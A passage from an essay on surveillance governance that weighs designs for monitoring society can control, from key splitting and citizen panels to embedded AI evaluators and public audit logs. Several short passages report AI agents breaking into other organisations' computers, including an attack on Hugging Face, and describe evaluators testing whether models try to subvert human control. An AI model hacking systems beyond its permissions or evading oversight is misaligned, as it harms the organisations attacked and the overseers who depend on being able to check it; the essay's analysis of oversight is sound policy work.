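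These democracies also corrected themselves while their agencies watched only part of what people did. The FBI can search the messages of only about 3 per cent of section 702's targets. Snowden copied thousands of secret files, flew to Hong Kong and met journalists in a hotel before his employer understood what he had done. In Bostrom's Panopticon, everyone would wear a camera around their neck, and Snowden's would have recorded him copying the first file.

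## Designs for monitoring that society can control

If a monitoring system watched its own staff as closely as everyone else, outsiders could not count on a leaker like Snowden and would need another way to discover abuses and stop them. Engineers and lawyers have suggested several designs. Each can be judged by how far it eases the five conflicts between Bostrom's argument and that of Acemoglu and Robinson, which concern reliability, building in advance, secrecy, general powers and worldwide reach.

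### Answering only the question that matters

Structured transparency lets officials learn one thing without seeing everything else. For example, the handler of an airport sniffer dog learns whether a suitcase contains explosives but not what else is in it. Bostrom thinks there may be "no fundamental barrier" to a surveillance system that works well and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

Cryptographers have built systems that do something similar with data. In 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used one to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. Software divided each encrypted bid among three servers, which belonged to the growers' association, a research project and the company that bought the beet. The servers computed the market price together, but none could read a bid alone.

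SecureDNA, a free screening service for companies that make DNA, applies the idea to biological weapons. It turns short pieces of each order into scrambled codes with the help of several servers, none of which can read the order. It then compares these codes with codes for known hazards. The supplier learns whether an order matches but cannot read the list of hazards. This eases the conflict over secrecy, because the public can know how the screening works without learning which sequences are on the list. But a supplier can decline to use the service where no law requires screening.

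The design works much less well for a general power. Someone has to choose the question, and whoever controls a list of hazards can add to it. There is no list for a weapon that nobody has invented, so software would have to guess from people's behaviour, and officials would have to look at the recordings to check the guess.

### Dividing the key among several people

A monitoring system could encrypt its recordings and divide the key among people who do not answer to the same boss, such as a judge, an opposition politician and the head of a civil liberties group. An official who wanted to open a recording would have to give them reasons, and each could refuse.

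In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out how to split a key among several people so that a set number of them must cooperate to recover it. Suppose the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of five keyholders receives a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, so any three keyholders can find the key. Two keyholders cannot, because a parabola through their points could cross the axis at any height.

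Requiring more keys makes abuse harder but also blocks more proper requests. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of proper requests. If the system requires all five keys:

chance that all five are corrupt = 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

chance that at least one wrongly refuses = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

| Keys required | Chance that enough keyholders are corrupt | Proper requests blocked |
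|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.003% |

Requiring three keys out of five would block about 12 proper requests in 10,000, too many for a system that has to stop 9,999 plotters in 10,000. Requiring only two would be reliable enough, but would leave an 8 per cent chance of abuse. Requiring a majority of nine keyholders would block fewer proper requests than three of five and make abuse less likely, but four more people would know about whatever danger the officials were investigating.

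All these figures assume that corrupting one keyholder makes it no easier to corrupt the next. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance that a president replaces all five with loyalists, and that bribes and threats to individuals account for the rest of each keyholder's 10 per cent chance of being corrupted. If the system requires all five keys, the chance of abuse is then 5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the earlier figure. If it requires three, the chance is 5.1 per cent. Requiring more keys in this case barely reduces the chance of abuse, but it still blocks more proper requests.

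The keyholders' independence therefore matters more than their number. They can lose that independence, as Enkidu did when he befriended Gilgamesh. A president who can dismiss the keyholders, as Trump dismissed members of the PCLOB, may in effect control all their keys.

The American government tried a version of this design in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, and investigators needed both halves to listen. Both agencies were in the executive branch, under the president. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it.

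The internet's address system provides a more successful example. Since 2010, volunteers from several countries have met a few times a year to help authorize use of its master key, and at least three of the seven assigned to a site must attend. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed one of these ceremonies for several days. The delay did no harm, but one that long could be disastrous if someone were about to release a pathogen.

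### A panel of a hundred citizens

In a note to his paper, Bostrom suggests sending suspicious recordings, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. If at least 10 of them think a recording deserves investigation, the authorities receive it with the identities restored.

Whether this protects innocent people depends on how suspicious the public is. If 5 per cent of people would find a recording suspicious, about 3 per cent of panels would forward it, but if 10 per cent would, about 55 per cent of panels would. So if one person in ten regarded members of some minority as suspicious whatever they did, most panels would forward recordings of them doing nothing wrong. Hiding faces would help little if viewers could still see a headscarf or hear an accent.

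The panels would also have to recognize real plotters. They would forward 9,999 of every 10,000 recordings of plotters only if about a quarter of the public found each one suspicious, which is doubtful for a weapon nobody has heard of. Requiring 20 votes would cut the share of panels that forward a recording from 55 per cent to 0.2 per cent when a tenth of the public finds it suspicious. But about one panel in ten would then let a plotter go even when a quarter of the public finds the recording suspicious.

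Reviewing the recordings would also take considerable work. If the software referred one recording of each person every year, the average person would have to watch 100 a year. Criminal juries show that randomly chosen citizens can make serious decisions, but jurors hear both sides and have time to discuss the evidence. Bostrom offers the panel only as an illustration.

### Warrants that people learn about later

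Courts already have a way to keep a search secret while it is under way and disclose it later. American investigators normally have to persuade a judge that they have good reason before they tap a telephone. The people named in the order should receive notice within 90 days of the end of the tap, unless a judge postpones it. The courts also publish yearly statistics on wiretaps.

An AI company could handle suspicious requests in much the same way. It would store them under code numbers, and an official would need a warrant to find out who made them. The user would learn about the search after a fixed delay, and the public would learn how many searches officials made and how many found anything.

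Monitoring can require warrants and still be fast enough for an emergency. American law lets the attorney general approve some intelligence surveillance immediately if officials then apply to the surveillance court within seven days. The court can also appoint an outside lawyer to argue against the government, so the judge can hear both sides.

The delay is the weak point because officials have reasons to extend it. In 2026, the government missed its own deadline for releasing the surveillance court's ruling on FBI search filters. It would be safer for the court to publish each ruling automatically unless a judge publicly grants more time. Powers granted for one purpose can also be used for others. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress made it easier to delay notifying people of searches, but police have used this power mostly in drug cases.

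Warrants do not resolve the conflict over general powers, because a judge asked to allow a search for an unknown weapon must either approve a very vague warrant or refuse a search that might have prevented a catastrophe.

### Checking chips without reading the work

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for data-centre inspectors to check whether a training run broke the rules without exposing the developer's code or its users' data. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in training, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model but doesn't reveal its contents. The developer would keep the full training records. Later, a computer that both sides trusted would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training, and the inspectors would learn only whether the results matched.

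Inspectors would need to repeat only a random sample. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the record, checking 60 random parts would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false part. If only 1 per cent were false, they would need to check about 300 parts for the same chance.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency designed instruments that could measure plutonium inside a sealed container and show inspectors only a red or green light. Engineers built prototypes, but the planned inspections never began. Similar instruments for chips are less mature because of the open problems that Baker and colleagues described.

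If the method works, it eases the conflict over worldwide reach better than any other design. China and the United States could each verify that the other was keeping an agreement without seeing its secrets or watching its citizens. The question would also be narrow enough to write into a treaty. But the method can't detect undeclared chips or a few people misusing an existing model at home.

### Expiry dates and destruction

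A surveillance programme with an expiry date ends unless its supporters win a vote to keep it, whereas normally it continues until its opponents win a vote to end it. The officials' permissions must expire on the same day as the law, because otherwise the surveillance continues, as Section 702 showed.

The recordings and equipment may also outlast the law. If a system stores only encrypted recordings, its operators can make every copy unreadable by destroying the key, as long as nobody has kept a spare. Destroying the equipment is harder to reverse. After Britain abolished its identity card scheme in 2010, contractors shredded about 500 hard drives from the scheme's register. But only about 15,000 people had cards, so few officials had come to depend on the register.

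Bostrom would have good reason to dislike expiry dates. If a legislature votes every two years and has a 10 per cent chance of failing to renew the system each time, there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one lapse in 20 years. If officials destroy the equipment after a lapse, replacing it could take years. They could delete only the recordings, but then a later ruler would still have most of what he needed for turnkey totalitarianism.

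### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. This design, which AI companies are now trying, involves no surveillance of the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

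Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) presented it as a sign that no government regulation would follow for now.

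Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four evaluators. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms of each arrangement.

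| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |

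Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually explicit about who decides what. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether they get any further access they ask for, and can request redactions. Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. It will take no payment from OpenAI, and it can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

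Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. And if an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report something embarrassing might reasonably keep quiet.

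None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may well do so, but the current terms fall far short of what Altman promised.

Anthropic offered evaluators access comparable to an employee's and chose Accenture as the first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with an AI company should be its evaluator.

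Embedded evaluators can see secrets that would be dangerous to publish, and they gain almost no power over the public. But they cannot stop a dangerous training run, and their only real sanction is to tell people what they found or that the company would not let them look. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for evaluators also include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, as long as the company can't keep extending it.

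### Audits by citizens, courts and the press

People outside the government could use AI to check how officials use a monitoring system, but they would need records that officials could not secretly change. Web browsers already rely on such records for the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Companies that issue certificates enter them in public logs. Each log has a fingerprint that depends on every entry, so anyone can tell if somebody has deleted one. In 2015 Google used these logs to discover that a company owned by Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own site without permission.

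A surveillance agency could log each search in the same way. It would publish the fingerprints and the number of searches, while courts and cleared auditors could read the entries. Officials would then be unable to alter the log later, but they could still make searches that the software never recorded, as happened at the FBI.

AI could then help auditors decide which entries to read. The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, of which about 100 probably broke a rule. If an AI auditor caught 90 per cent of the improper searches and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, people would read about 460 entries instead of 7,413 but miss about ten improper searches. Courts and newspapers would also need AI systems that the agency did not supply and could not monitor.

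The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face shows how much such audits still need to improve. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. AI can help investigators search a huge set of records, but people still have to check what it finds.

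### Bullock, Hammond and Krier's recommendations

Bullock and colleagues would combine several of these safeguards. They want privacy-enhancing technology to counter government surveillance, and research into how AI systems reach their decisions. They would keep people in charge of AI inside government agencies and use large online forums to give citizens more say. They want governments to update antitrust law to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power.

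In an article for ARI, an advocacy group, Bullock writes that human control would in practice require an AI system to explain its recommendation to an official, who would formally approve any high-stakes decision. This is sensible, but how well it works depends on how much time the official has. Someone who must decide 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably approve most of them.

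Their most distinctive recommendation is that governments at every level, from city councils upward, rehearse for powerful AI. Officials would work through scenarios, look for ways their institutions could fail and test new arrangements locally. Such exercises could ease the conflict over building monitoring systems in advance. A country could rehearse an emergency search with real judges and keyholders but invented data. It would learn how long they took to respond without first recording everyone. However, officials would control most of these measures, and Bullock and colleagues say little about what citizens could do if the officials lost interest.

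### Who can switch the safeguards off

Most of these safeguards work only while the people in charge cooperate.

| Design | Nearest working example | How the people in charge could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured transparency | Danish beet auction and DNA screening | Change what the system looks for |
| Several keyholders | The internet's master key | Replace the keyholders, or copy recordings before encryption |
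| Citizens' panel | Criminal juries | Send recordings straight to the police |
| Warrant with delayed notice | American wiretap orders | Keep extending the delay |
| Private checks on training | Prototype nuclear instruments | Use undeclared chips or turn inspectors away |
| Expiry and destruction | Britain's identity register | Keep secret copies |
| Embedded evaluators | Pilots at OpenAI | Restrict access or end the agreement |
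| Public audits with AI | Public logs of website certificates | Make searches without recording them |

A monitoring system can be harder to take over if it needs regular outside consent to keep running. Governments could require renewable certificates for surveillance equipment, as some designers propose for AI chips. Cameras and servers would shut down each month unless, say, five of nine keyholders from courts, opposition parties and citizens' groups renewed the equipment's certificates. If a president dismissed the keyholders, the system would stop unless he could give their keys to their replacements.

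No government seems to have built a large surveillance system this way. Engineers under the president's control could eventually remove the lock or install new equipment, so the design would mainly delay them. But during the delay, people could protest, go to court or refuse to do the work while the government still had no working cameras.

A plotter could use the same feature to turn the system off by killing or threatening five keyholders. The designers could let the system run for a week without a certificate while the courts or citizens' groups chose replacements, but a president could also use that week to find his opponents.
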